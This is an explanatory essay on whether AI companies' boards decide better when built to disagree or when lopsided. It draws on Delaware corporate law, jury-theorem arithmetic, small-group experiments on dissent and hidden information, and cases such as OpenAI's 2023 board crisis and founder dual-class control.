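# Board Composition at AI Companies: Do Boards Built to Disagree Decide Better Than Lopsided Ones?

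## What a board of directors does and how it can be lopsided

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a corporation. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, approve the company's main plans and can be sued over how they made those decisions. People outside an AI developer have more reason than usual to care who its directors are, because a handful of them can decide whether a powerful model goes on sale. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all adopted unusual corporate structures, partly out of concern for safety.

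A deliberative board has members who hold differing views and have the information to argue them, and no person or bloc can routinely outvote the rest. On a lopsided board, one person, faction or outlook reliably prevails. Which kind makes better decisions about AI is an open question, and the answer depends partly on company law.

### What directors decide

Much of that law comes from Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a company's business is run "by or under the direction of" its board. At a large company, managers nearly always run the business under the board's direction. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the state, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, adds risk oversight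 in its principles of corporate governance, which means directors decide which risks the company will accept and how much of each. At an AI developer, for example, a board might adopt a rule that no model ships until it passes certain safety tests, and employees would design those tests, run them and write up the results.

Directors may see the job differently. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) cites a questionnaire in which 75% of directors said that they set strategy and overall direction. Only 45% named overseeing top management, and 26% named hiring, firing and succession. The figures date from the early 1990s and hardly any of the respondents were American, so they are a loose guide to the boards of American AI companies today.

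A director has no authority alone. The board acts by vote, normally by a majority of the directors present. It can assign a subject such as audit or safety to a committee of one or more directors, and in Delaware the board can give that committee nearly all of its own powers. A non-voting observer attends meetings, reads the papers and may speak, which suits an investor who wants to stay informed without taking on a director's legal duties.

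Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are obligations to act for the company's benefit and not their own. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, though Delaware courts typically step in only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that later looks foolish if most directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith. The duties run to the company and all its shareholders, even for a director who owes the seat to one investor. The OECD says a board should not act as "an assembly of individual representatives from various constituencies".

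### Who chooses the directors

Appointment power is the legal right to elect or remove particular directors. In the simplest company, each share carries one vote, and whoever holds most of the shares picks the board. Founders often change this with super-voting shares, which carry several votes each. If a founder owns 15% of a company's shares, with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one vote, the founder casts 150 of every 235 votes, about 64%, and can elect the board without any other shareholder's support.

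A person or group in that position is a controller. Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder also covers anyone with a contractual right to name a majority of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to have the same power as a majority holder. A charter can also reserve board seats for one class of shares. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, often insist on board seats as a condition of investing.

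An independent director is one who is not an employee and has no material tie to the company or its managers. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE, 2026) requires most directors of a listed company to be independent, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes. According to Cooley's *Comparison of Nasdaq and NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements* (2024), Nasdaq's test generally rules out anyone the company employed in the past three years. Neither exchange's rules apply to private companies. Adams (2017), in *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them*, points out that regulators and researchers want independence of thought but count the absence of measurable conflicts instead. A director can therefore pass every test and still agree with the chief executive about everything.

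Two legal forms matter especially for AI companies. A nonprofit parent, such as OpenAI's, is an organisation without owners that appoints a company's directors. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic both take this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its public purpose.

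On the latest ruling, this duty does not constrain directors much. In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) that directors of public benefit corporations do not have the usual duty to seek the best price when control of a company changes hands. The court left open whether it might examine such deals more closely on some other standard. It dismissed the case because the statute protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less. Because the law requires directors to weigh the mission but leaves how they do so almost entirely to them, it matters a good deal who they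 are.

### What directors know

Directors depend on the people they supervise for information. *Rethinking the Boardroom* (Krishnamachari, Rajgopal and Iyengar, 2025) reports complaints from directors, investors and legal scholars at a Columbia Business School workshop that boards often have no source but the chief executive and other senior executives. Boards also typically have no staff of their own to check what they hear, according to the same complaints. This is testimony from interested people rather than a measurement, but *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap and calls it severe in some situations. It cites an older Deloitte study, which found that the figures directors received were often not the ones they considered important.

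The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, although Delaware courts expect directors to read those reports critically. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach doubt that a board could detect wrongdoing by managers unless outside auditors, regulators or the press found it first.

Boards have partial remedies. The OECD recommends giving directors direct access to people such as the chief risk officer, and outside advice at the company's expense. The Columbia participants wanted boards to hire their own analysts. Larcker and colleagues expect AI tools to narrow the gap by letting directors search company records themselves. They add that boards may not want unlimited access, for legal reasons, and that current models make many errors.

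### Three ways to be lopsided

A board can be lopsided in its votes and appointment powers, its views, or its information. These are easy to confuse, so a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an AI developer has seven directors with one vote each, so four votes carry any motion. They are voting on whether to release a model that did badly on one safety test.

Power on a board can be lopsided even when opinion is not. Suppose a trust appoints four of the seven directors, which gives it control on paper. Its appointees are a former regulator who wants to wait, a security engineer who would like the test repeated, an economist who worries that a rival will ship first, and a doctor who wants the model in hospitals by spring. The economist and the doctor side with the three investor directors, and the motion to release the model passes five to two.

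Now suppose that seven different bodies appoint one director each, so no one controls the board. All seven directors made their money at fast-growing software companies and regard delay as the real danger. They approve the release in ten minutes. Although the charter doesn't concentrate power, none of these directors would have asked about the failed test.

A board can also be lopsided when its directors have equal votes and mixed opinions but unequal information. For example, the chief executive, who holds one of the seven seats, might be the only director who has seen the full results, while the other six have a two-page summary from the chief executive's staff. They could argue sincerely for three hours, but only about what the summary included.

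On real boards, one imbalance tends to produce another. The economist knows that the trust can decline to reappoint them. Chief executives often have a large say in who joins the board, according to Krishnamachari and colleagues, and fill seats from their own networks, which narrows the range of opinion without changing anyone's voting power. A Delaware charter can also give some directors more votes than others, so a chair with seven votes can outvote six colleagues with one each.

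Outsiders can see only some of this. Legal documents set out seats and appointment rights, though private companies may not publish them all. What directors think and know comes out in discussion, but Adams notes that researchers cannot observe how boards reach decisions. Some boards may in effect be dictatorships, while others work by consensus. Minutes are little help because, as the Columbia participants complained, they are vague or sanitised.

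### What "better" could mean

Whether one kind of board outperforms another depends on how performance is measured. An AI developer's board can be judged on at least four measures, which can rank the same boards differently.

Financial results, such as revenue, valuation and the price at which a company can raise money, are the easiest to find, but they omit most harm to people outside the company. They are also misleading when used to compare companies. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach give the example of two firms, one with a larger board and worse results. The two may face different problems, and each may already have the board size that suits it best. If so, shrinking the larger board would make things worse. Similarly, an AI developer might recruit dissenting directors because it was already in trouble.

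The quality of the process is a better basis for judging a board's decision. Delaware courts look at how much time directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. One could ask the same questions about a decision to release a model, and also ask whether anyone argued against it. But boards can stage the process. Law firms advise them to document their deliberations with later litigation in mind, so the record is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

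Most people who worry about AI would probably judge a board by how many errors it catches before they cause harm. These are hard to count, because a board that never stops a release may have excellent managers or may not be paying attention. A fair count also has to include false alarms, since a board could catch every error by stopping every release, but it would block a lot of useful work.

The last possible measure is fidelity to a stated mission. Public benefit corporations must report on this to shareholders at least every two years, but the board sets the objectives, chooses the standards and assesses its own success. The public sees the report only if the company's charter or bylaws require it or the company chooses to publish it.

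Decision quality here means how well a decision used the available information and weighed the risks, regardless of how it turned out. A careless board can be lucky for a long time. If a board approved releases without reading the test results, and each release carried an independent 10% chance of serious harm, the chance of ten releases in a row going well would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Roughly one such board in three would therefore get through ten releases without serious harm, while a careful board that accepted a 2% risk for good reasons could still cause serious harm with its first release.

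### Why AI developers are an odd case

Banks and drug makers share some of what follows, but AI developers combine several features that make a board's job harder.

Few directors can judge the technical risks themselves. Krishnamachari and colleagues describe boards that don't understand a subject such as AI and rely on experts selected by management. Because AI is an AI developer's whole business, the usual information gap between directors and management is wider there.

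Much of the potential harm falls on outsiders, who have no vote. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider outsiders' interests only as far as doing so serves shareholders, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider those interests, but outsiders cannot enforce that requirement.

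A company's need for money can also make its board lopsided. Running large AI systems takes enormous computing power, and investors who supply the capital want influence in return. MPower, the student lender in the *Drakes Landing* case, shows how quickly investors can gain control of a board. It was short of cash, and two lenders who already held about a quarter of its shares offered a rescue. In exchange, they got the right to designate seven directors, a majority of the board, and an option that could raise their stake to about 85%. MPower's charter included a public mission throughout. An AI developer between funding rounds could face the same bargain on a much larger scale.

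Finally, staff can threaten to quit, which may prevent directors from using their power even when they hold every vote. According to Fan and Nguyen, nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

### Four views

Supporters of a board built to disagree think that directors with different outlooks, good information and no standing majority will catch mistakes that a like-minded group would miss. Those who prefer a single controller, or a board that shares one outlook, reply that AI moves quickly and that clear responsibility and a steady strategy matter more than debate. Others want a deliberately lopsided board, with a majority answerable to a public mission, because they expect a balanced board to gradually come to favour its investors. Some consider the board's make-up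 secondary, because even good directors can do little without the legal power to stop a project, the information to know when they should, and enough control over money and staff to enforce the decision.

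## The case for boards built to disagree

Every director is sometimes wrong. People who favour a deliberative board argue that directors who make mistakes for different reasons can correct one another, as long as no single director's mistake can decide the vote. They support this with mathematical arguments and experiments on small groups.

### What a majority vote can do

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. His result, the jury theorem, concerns a group of n people (an odd number, to avoid ties) voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person has the same chance, p, of voting for the right answer, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. The chance P that the majority is right is then:

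P = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. Each term gives the chance that exactly k people are right, and the sum covers every k large enough to be a majority. If p is above one half, P rises toward 1 as the group grows.

Suppose seven directors judge independently whether a model is safe to release, and each is right 65% of the time. The chance that exactly four of them are right is about 27%. For five it is 30%, for six 18%, and for all seven 5%. A majority of the board is therefore right about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for a single director.

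Now suppose four of the directors always vote with the chair. Those five votes decide every question, so the board is right exactly when the chair is right, which is 65% of the time. The other two directors can't change the result, however good their judgment is.

A bloc can make a board's decisions worse without holding a majority. If the chair and two allies vote as one while the other four directors vote independently, the board is right about 70% of the time. Deference to the chair does about as much harm. If each of the other six directors copies the chair half the time and votes independently otherwise, the board is right 68% of the time and loses most of the 15 percentage points it gained by having seven members.

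### When the arithmetic fails

Real boards rarely meet Condorcet's assumptions fully, and independence is the hardest to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who vote in secret, without influencing one another, can still make the same mistakes because they have read the same evidence or learned to think about it in the same way.

The obvious shared influence on a board is management's report. Suppose the report is sound four times out of five, and each director votes correctly 75% of the time after reading a sound report but only 25% of the time after reading a misleading one. Each director is still right 65% of the time overall, but a board of seven is now right about 76% of the time, instead of the 80% it would reach if directors made their errors independently. Adding directors could never raise the board's accuracy above 80%, because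 a large group that has read a misleading report will almost certainly get the answer wrong. Past a certain point, a board therefore gains more from a second source of information than from another director.

Condorcet also assumed that each voter is right more often than not. When voters are right less than half the time, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single voter. For example, if seven independent directors are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 39% of the time. Directors could easily be this unreliable on a technical question about which most of them share a misconception, and the board would then do better to follow one competent member.

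The last assumption is that a right answer exists. There is a right answer to whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon, even if nobody learns it for years, but there may not be one to how much of that risk to accept in return for better medical research.

The theorem doesn't measure how independent a particular company's directors are, but it does clarify what kind of diversity matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between members who differ in how accurate they are and members who are equally accurate for different reasons. Only the second kind of difference helps a majority cancel out errors. Seven directors who look alike but have worked in intelligence, medicine, insurance and chip-making might therefore add much more than seven of varied age, sex and nationality who all learned about AI from the same few people.

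### Facts that only one director knows

Directors also talk before they vote, which Condorcet's formula leaves out. Talking should help, since each director can tell the others things they don't know. But psychologists have found that groups often fail to share this information, especially when sharing it matters most.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave an example that applies easily to a board. Suppose seven facts favour delaying a release, four favour going ahead, and all eleven matter equally. Three directors all know the four facts for release and one of the facts for delay. Each also knows two facts for delay that the others don't. Each director therefore sees four reasons to release and three to delay, and prefers release, although together they know seven reasons to delay. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because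 the group can identify the better option only by combining facts that each member alone knows.

The directors could discover the better option by listing everything they know. Stasser and Titus predicted that most groups would not, for two reasons. A fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up, because more people can remember it. If each director has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer. In the example, both tendencies favour release.

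They tested this on university students, who read about three candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, and all four of B's strengths but only one of B's weaknesses. Together, the four members still had every fact. The researchers defined the best candidate as the one whom the group's combined information favoured, so the experiment measured decision quality.

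According to Collins's summary of the result in *Group deliberation*, groups with full information chose the best candidate 83% of the time, while groups whose members each held only part of that information rarely did. Members' recall before and after the discussion suggested that talking had mostly preserved their distorted views of the candidates.

In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave half the information to every member and divided the rest among them. The groups spent more time on what they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected how well they decided. A board could therefore spend most of a long meeting going over the briefing paper without making a better decision.

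### Does disagreement bring the facts out?

Stasser and Titus suspected that group members would share more information if they began by disagreeing, so they had some groups start out divided. But groups with information split among their members still generally chose whichever candidate had the most support at the start.

Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) provided better evidence in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. No member could identify the best candidate from their own information, but each group could by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members initially disagreed found the best candidate significantly more often, and more often still if one member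 already favoured that candidate.

Divided groups had an advantage even when every member started out wrong. This is the most useful finding for anyone choosing directors, because they can't know in advance which directors will be right. Divided groups probably did better because people who disagree have to give reasons, and those reasons include facts the others haven't heard. Klocke (2007) notes in *Decision Making in Small Groups* that the groups in this experiment that brought up and repeated more information were more likely to find the best candidate.

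Asking one director to argue the other side may not replace real disagreement. Companies have long used such devil's advocates, and assigning one is much easier than recruiting people who really disagree. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the part. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led people to come up with more and better solutions than any of the three, even when the others knew the advocate believed the assigned position. This suggests that people discount an argument once they know it was assigned.

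Nemeth's team measured the ideas people produced, but a board with many good ideas can still choose badly. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, came closer to a boardroom setting by studying 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. The study tested whether groups of three sought information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement within the group reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. This supports Nemeth's conclusion, though it used a different task and measure.

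A devil's advocate may still be better than nothing. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups using one made better recommendations on a business case than groups told to reach consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the outcome, which matters for a board because its members have to keep working together after the vote.

These experiments support the case for a deliberative board, but they only loosely resemble a board meeting. The researchers built each problem so that the group already held the answer. A real board may not, especially if its directors have all read only the same summary from management. The members of a laboratory group also usually want the same thing, whereas a director who owes the seat to an investor may have reasons to keep quiet. *Dissent as a facilitator* (Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang, 2009) suggests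 that minority dissent is especially useful, but concludes that researchers still need to learn how organisations can best use it. According to the review *Information sampling in group decision making*, groups can decide badly even after discussing the facts without bias.

The members of these laboratory groups also had roughly equal standing, so nobody could simply ignore the dissenter, as some directors on a real board often can. Fan and Nguyen describe the board of FairX, a trading start-up, whose three directors were its two co-founders and an appointee of a venture capital firm that owned about 15% of the company. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to buy FairX, the investor's director opposed the sale and the founders outvoted him. The founders may well have been right to sell, but two directors who can settle a question between them have little need to find out why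 the third disagrees. Supporters of a deliberative board therefore want balanced votes as well as mixed opinions.

### Groupthink

People who argue for dissent on boards often appeal to groupthink, a term that the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy's able advisers could have approved the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. He argued that members of a close-knit group can value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. He thought this was most likely when the group was cut off from outsiders, under stress and led by someone who had made a preference clear.

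Groupthink is a plausible description of some boards, but the evidence for it as a theory is weak. Janis relied mainly on historical cases, and he knew how each had ended before he looked for symptoms. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, pointed out that most of the later support also came from retrospective studies of famous failures, and that experiments had not confirmed the full set of causes and symptoms Janis proposed. To show that groupthink causes bad decisions, researchers would also need to know how often the same symptoms come before good ones. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs using records that had since become public, and argued that Kennedy's political calculations explained more of the decision than his advisers' wish to agree.

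The claim about close-knit groups has held up particularly badly. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a fictional case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. But when each member had some clues that nobody else did, groups in which at least two people already knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew, while strangers tended just to add up their opinions.

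Directors who know one another well may therefore find it easier to say something unwelcome. A company that wants debate should probably recruit people with different views and give them time to get acquainted, rather than treat friendliness as a warning sign. The case for a deliberative board doesn't depend on Janis's theory, since the hidden-profile experiments show how like-minded groups go wrong without assuming that anyone craves approval.

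### Can a varied group beat the best people?

In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page make the bolder claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. If so, an AI developer might be wrong to fill its board with the seven most accomplished candidates. People who cite the claim often leave out the mechanism behind it.

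In a computer simulation, Hong and Page placed 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem-solver searches for a high value using three numbers, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, the solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve on the position.

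The researchers ranked the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten picked at random. The random group scored about two points higher on average. The ten best had similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places, whereas a member of the random group could often find a way forward.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). They assumed that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress, and that the pool is large enough to contain many copies of every solver, including the best. The group of "best" solvers then consists entirely of copies of one individual, and ten copies get no further than one. Thompson objected that the theorem adds little to its assumptions, so it can't support claims about real teams. She also argued that the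 random group in the simulation did well because of its randomness, which computer scientists have long used to stop search programs from getting stuck.

Defenders have replied with some success. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer used further simulations to argue that the variety of rules in a group explains its performance, however one selects the members. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on the problem. A varied group wins when neighbouring points have unrelated values, but a group of experts can do better when the values change more smoothly, so that a solver who is good at one problem tends to be good at similar ones.

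Thompson's criticism of the theorem still seems right, and nobody should use the theorem to show that diversity beats ability in general. The simulation does show that, on some problems, a variety of approaches can help more than a little extra individual skill. But every solver in the simulation can see the value of each point and agrees that higher is better, so the group adopts a good suggestion as soon as somebody makes it. Directors seldom have such a clear, shared measure. One may propose a safer way to release a model, such as offering it to hospitals first, and the others may not recognise it as an improvement. Hong and Page's model is therefore more relevant to how a board finds options than to how it chooses between them.

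### Differences in knowledge, forecasts and values

Whether discussion can settle a disagreement depends on what the directors disagree about. Suppose an AI developer's board is divided over whether to release a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. One director favors release because she hasn't heard that a contractor got past the model's safeguards in an afternoon. This disagreement comes from a difference in knowledge, so a colleague can resolve it by telling her.

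Suppose that everyone has now heard about the contractor, and two directors with the same facts still disagree about the risk. One thinks there is a 2% chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital within a year, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. They can narrow the gap by explaining how they reached their numbers, asking how often criminals misused earlier models, or agreeing on a test whose result would change both their minds. They may still disagree after that, but in a year they will know more about whose judgement to trust.

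Suppose finally that they settle on 5%. One director thinks that risk is acceptable in exchange for helping thousands of companies repair their software. The other thinks a company has no right to impose it on patients who never agreed to it. Pooling information won't settle the question, because they now differ in values and neither is missing a fact. More discussion might still clarify each position or change a director's mind about what matters.

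The jury theorem is also of little use here unless questions about values have a right answer for the majority to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that they might. Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist, but a society could agree on a standard in advance, and a vote could then be right or wrong by that standard. A company's charter might provide such a standard. But a charter that commits a company to "benefit humanity" leaves directors to argue about what the phrase means, and they may in effect be voting on different questions. One could be asking whether the release will do more good than harm, and another whether it will wrong anyone.

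There is still a case for balanced power when values differ, but it rests more on fairness and compromise than on accuracy. If no faction can prevail alone, each has to offer the others something, perhaps a smaller release or a fund to help hospitals improve their security. People who will bear the risk may find such a decision easier to accept than one made by a single founder. However, a board divided over values may fail to decide at all.

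A chair who mistakes a dispute about values for a dispute about facts might commission another safety report that changes nobody's vote. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because directors who attribute a colleague's objection to ideology may never ask what she knows.

### A small circle of investors and founders

Fan and Nguyen apply some of this reasoning to AI companies, although they don't use the jury theorem. They describe the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, as an insular world. Investors don't yet know which developer will win, so some venture capital firms have stakes in several rivals. Large technology companies do too, and they also supply the computing power the developers need.

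An investor with money in three competing developers has an obvious conflict of interest and is also a poor source of independent judgement. If all three take directors or advice from the same few firms, their boards could all pick up the same mistaken belief about how dangerous the next models will be. A customer or regulator who is reassured because three companies reached the same conclusion may be relying on one opinion.

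According to Fan and Nguyen, Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that five people, including the two of them, should govern OpenAI. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. When OpenAI began in 2015, only Altman and Musk sat on its board. Fan and Nguyen think it highly unlikely that the founders had the expertise to judge what was best for everyone else.

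Fan and Nguyen make a similar complaint about some later directors. Holden Karnofsky, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley all had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement give great weight to the distant future. Fan and Nguyen argue that the predominance of such a like-minded group narrowed the board's range of views and may have distracted it from practical problems.

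This is the weakest part of their argument. They infer what board members thought from the organisations those members belonged to, and they give no example of a fact the board missed or an option it failed to consider because of a shared outlook. The board's makeup doesn't fit the argument very well either, because its members did not all think alike. Karnofsky left in 2021, so by November 2023 Toner and McCauley held two of the six seats. The other four belonged to Altman, two of his co-founders and the chief executive of another technology company.

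Fan and Nguyen propose that state law require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, modeled on the audit committee that listed companies must have. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, recruited from universities, AI laboratories and elsewhere in the private sector. The safety committee would arrange regular safety audits, consult experts inside and outside the company, and recommend rules for the full board to adopt. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost young companies money they would rather spend on their models, but think the danger justifies it.

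Such a committee would give a board a source of information other than the chief executive, which the hidden-profile experiments suggest is valuable. It would do less to bring in outsiders, because AI safety is a small field in which many of the experts have worked for the same few companies. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' own trade body, could publish the list of possible members. The committee would still need a majority of the board to accept any rules it recommended.

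### Members of the public on the board

Yoshua Bengio has said that companies building powerful AI systems must have independent directors who represent the interests of society. Bengio is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for helping develop the methods behind modern AI. *'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert* (Milmo, 2023) reported his view shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI companies* also quotes him calling for "an inclusive set of people" who could see what was going on inside a company and act differently from regulators.

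A regulator typically works from a list of rules and sees what the company is required to show it, while a director reads the board papers every month and can ask about a project long before there is a product. Members of the public might also notice things that insiders overlook. A head teacher, for example, may have a better idea than an engineer or an investor of what fifteen-year-olds will do with a new chatbot.

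The Corporate Governance Institute, which sells training to directors, accepts the principle but warns that putting members of the public on a board with executives and experienced outside directors would be disruptive. It says the other directors might regard them as a nuisance before seeing any benefit.

The more serious worry is that new members may be less competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding a member who is less accurate than the rest lowers the average accuracy but also makes it easier for the majority to outvote an individual's mistake. Either effect can be larger. If five independent directors are each right 65% of the time, their majority vote is right about 76% of the time. Adding two members of the public who are each right 60% of the time raises that to 78%. If the newcomers are right only 55% of the time, it falls to 75%.

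These figures depend on the original five thinking independently, which Bengio's supporters doubt. If three of the five always vote together, they have a majority, so the board is right 65% of the time. If the same two newcomers then join, each right only 55% of the time, the three no longer control the result, and the board is right about 68% of the time. People who would slightly weaken a board of independent experts can therefore improve a lopsided one, even though they are worse judges than anyone already on it.

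The gain is small, and it disappears if the newcomers defer to the experts. A lay director seems quite likely to defer when facing a technical argument from someone who has built these systems for twenty years. Training and the right to consult outside experts would help, but both take time, and a director who spends three years learning the subject from the company's own engineers may end up thinking as they do.

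A director's legal duties would also prevent a member of the public on an ordinary company's board from simply voting for whatever the public wanted, though a director of a public benefit corporation would have more room to consider the public's wishes.

LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio helps to lead, hasn't followed the most literal version of his proposal. It describes its appointees as global leaders. Its directors include the head of Mila, a Quebec AI institute, and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce, and a former prime minister of Sweden joined its advisory council. They bring experience from outside the AI industry, but few people would call them ordinary members of the public. LawZero is only loosely comparable to a commercial developer, though, because a nonprofit has no shareholders whose interests such directors would need to counterbalance.

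The hardest practical question may be who chooses the public's representatives. If the chief executive chooses them, they are likely to be agreeable. An election would favour candidates with money or fame, and a government could use its appointees to protect its own interests. A company could draw names by lot, as courts do for juries, from a pool of willing citizens and give those chosen a year's training before they vote. These directors would owe their seats to nobody in the industry, but people with no experience of running a company would be helping to run one of the most complicated in the world.

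## The case for a single controller or a like-minded board

Many founders would expect a board of outsiders with differing views to make slow, muddled decisions. They would rather have one person with enough votes to settle any question, or directors who already agree on the company's direction. Wang and Binnie (2026) report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that founder-led companies now routinely issue dual-class shares, which give insiders extra votes, when they go public. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing for a listing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one.

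### What one person can do faster or better

The simplest argument for a controller is speed. In April 2012, Mark Zuckerberg agreed over a weekend to buy the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that he told the board of Facebook, now Meta, when the deal was nearly done. A controller can also act quickly to stop harm. If an AI developer discovers on a Saturday night that criminals are using its newest model to break into hospitals' computer systems, the controller can withdraw it without waiting to reach the other directors.

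One person can also keep to a strategy more easily than a group can. Suppose a board of three must decide whether to publish a new model for anyone to download, sell access to it, or hold it back. The first director ranks the options in that order. The second prefers selling, then holding back, then publishing. The third prefers holding back, but thinks that if anyone gets the model then everyone should, and so ranks publishing second and selling last. Two of the three prefer publishing to selling, two prefer selling to holding back, and two prefer holding back to publishing. Whatever the board chooses, a majority would rather do something else. Its policy could therefore depend on which two options the chair puts to a vote, whereas a controller with any one of these rankings would have a clear first choice.

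Clear responsibility is harder to illustrate but probably matters as much. When seven directors approve a bad release, each can blame the other six, or the committee that studied it. If one person decides, everyone knows whom to blame, which should make that person more careful, though perhaps only if somebody can hold them to account.

The reason founders most often give for keeping control is protection from investors who want quick returns. In 2006, Yahoo offered about $1 billion for two-year-old Facebook. Peter Thiel, an early investor and director, recalled that he and another investor on the board thought the company should probably take the money. Mark Zuckerberg, who was 22, opened the meeting by saying that they obviously weren't going to sell, and they didn't. Meta is now worth more than a thousand times that offer. But people tell this story because it ended well. Groupon, whose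 founders also kept control through special voting shares when it went public, turned down about $6 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than $1 billion ten years later.

Elon Musk has applied the argument to AI. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that in 2025 he said he needed more votes at Tesla, his car company, to feel comfortable building up its AI work, because activist investors might otherwise take the company over. He said he wanted enough control to keep Tesla on a good course, but "not so much control that I can’t be thrown out if I go crazy".

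Condorcet's formula can favour a controller even when every director is right more often than not. If seven independent directors are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time, so a founder who is right 75% of the time does better alone. The founder might also care more about safety than investors do, and could hold back a profitable model without persuading anyone. However, someone has to identify this founder in advance, and nobody can correct the choice later if the founder's judgement gets worse or they stop caring about safety.

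### Why a less intrusive board may learn more

Another defence of friendly boards concerns what directors get to know. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) argues that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that monitors the chief executive lightly. An earlier working paper of the same title (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) sets out the steps of the argument.

In their model, a company must choose one project from many. The chief executive knows which group of projects is worth considering. The directors have the expertise to identify the best one, but usually only if the chief executive shares that information. The chief executive prefers a slightly different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also enjoys being in charge.

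The board can use what it learns to advise the chief executive, who remains free to choose, or to take over the decision. The chief executive likes getting advice but hates losing control of the decision. However, any information that improves the advice also makes the directors more inclined to take over, because they know enough to choose well themselves. A chief executive who expects this may tell them nothing.

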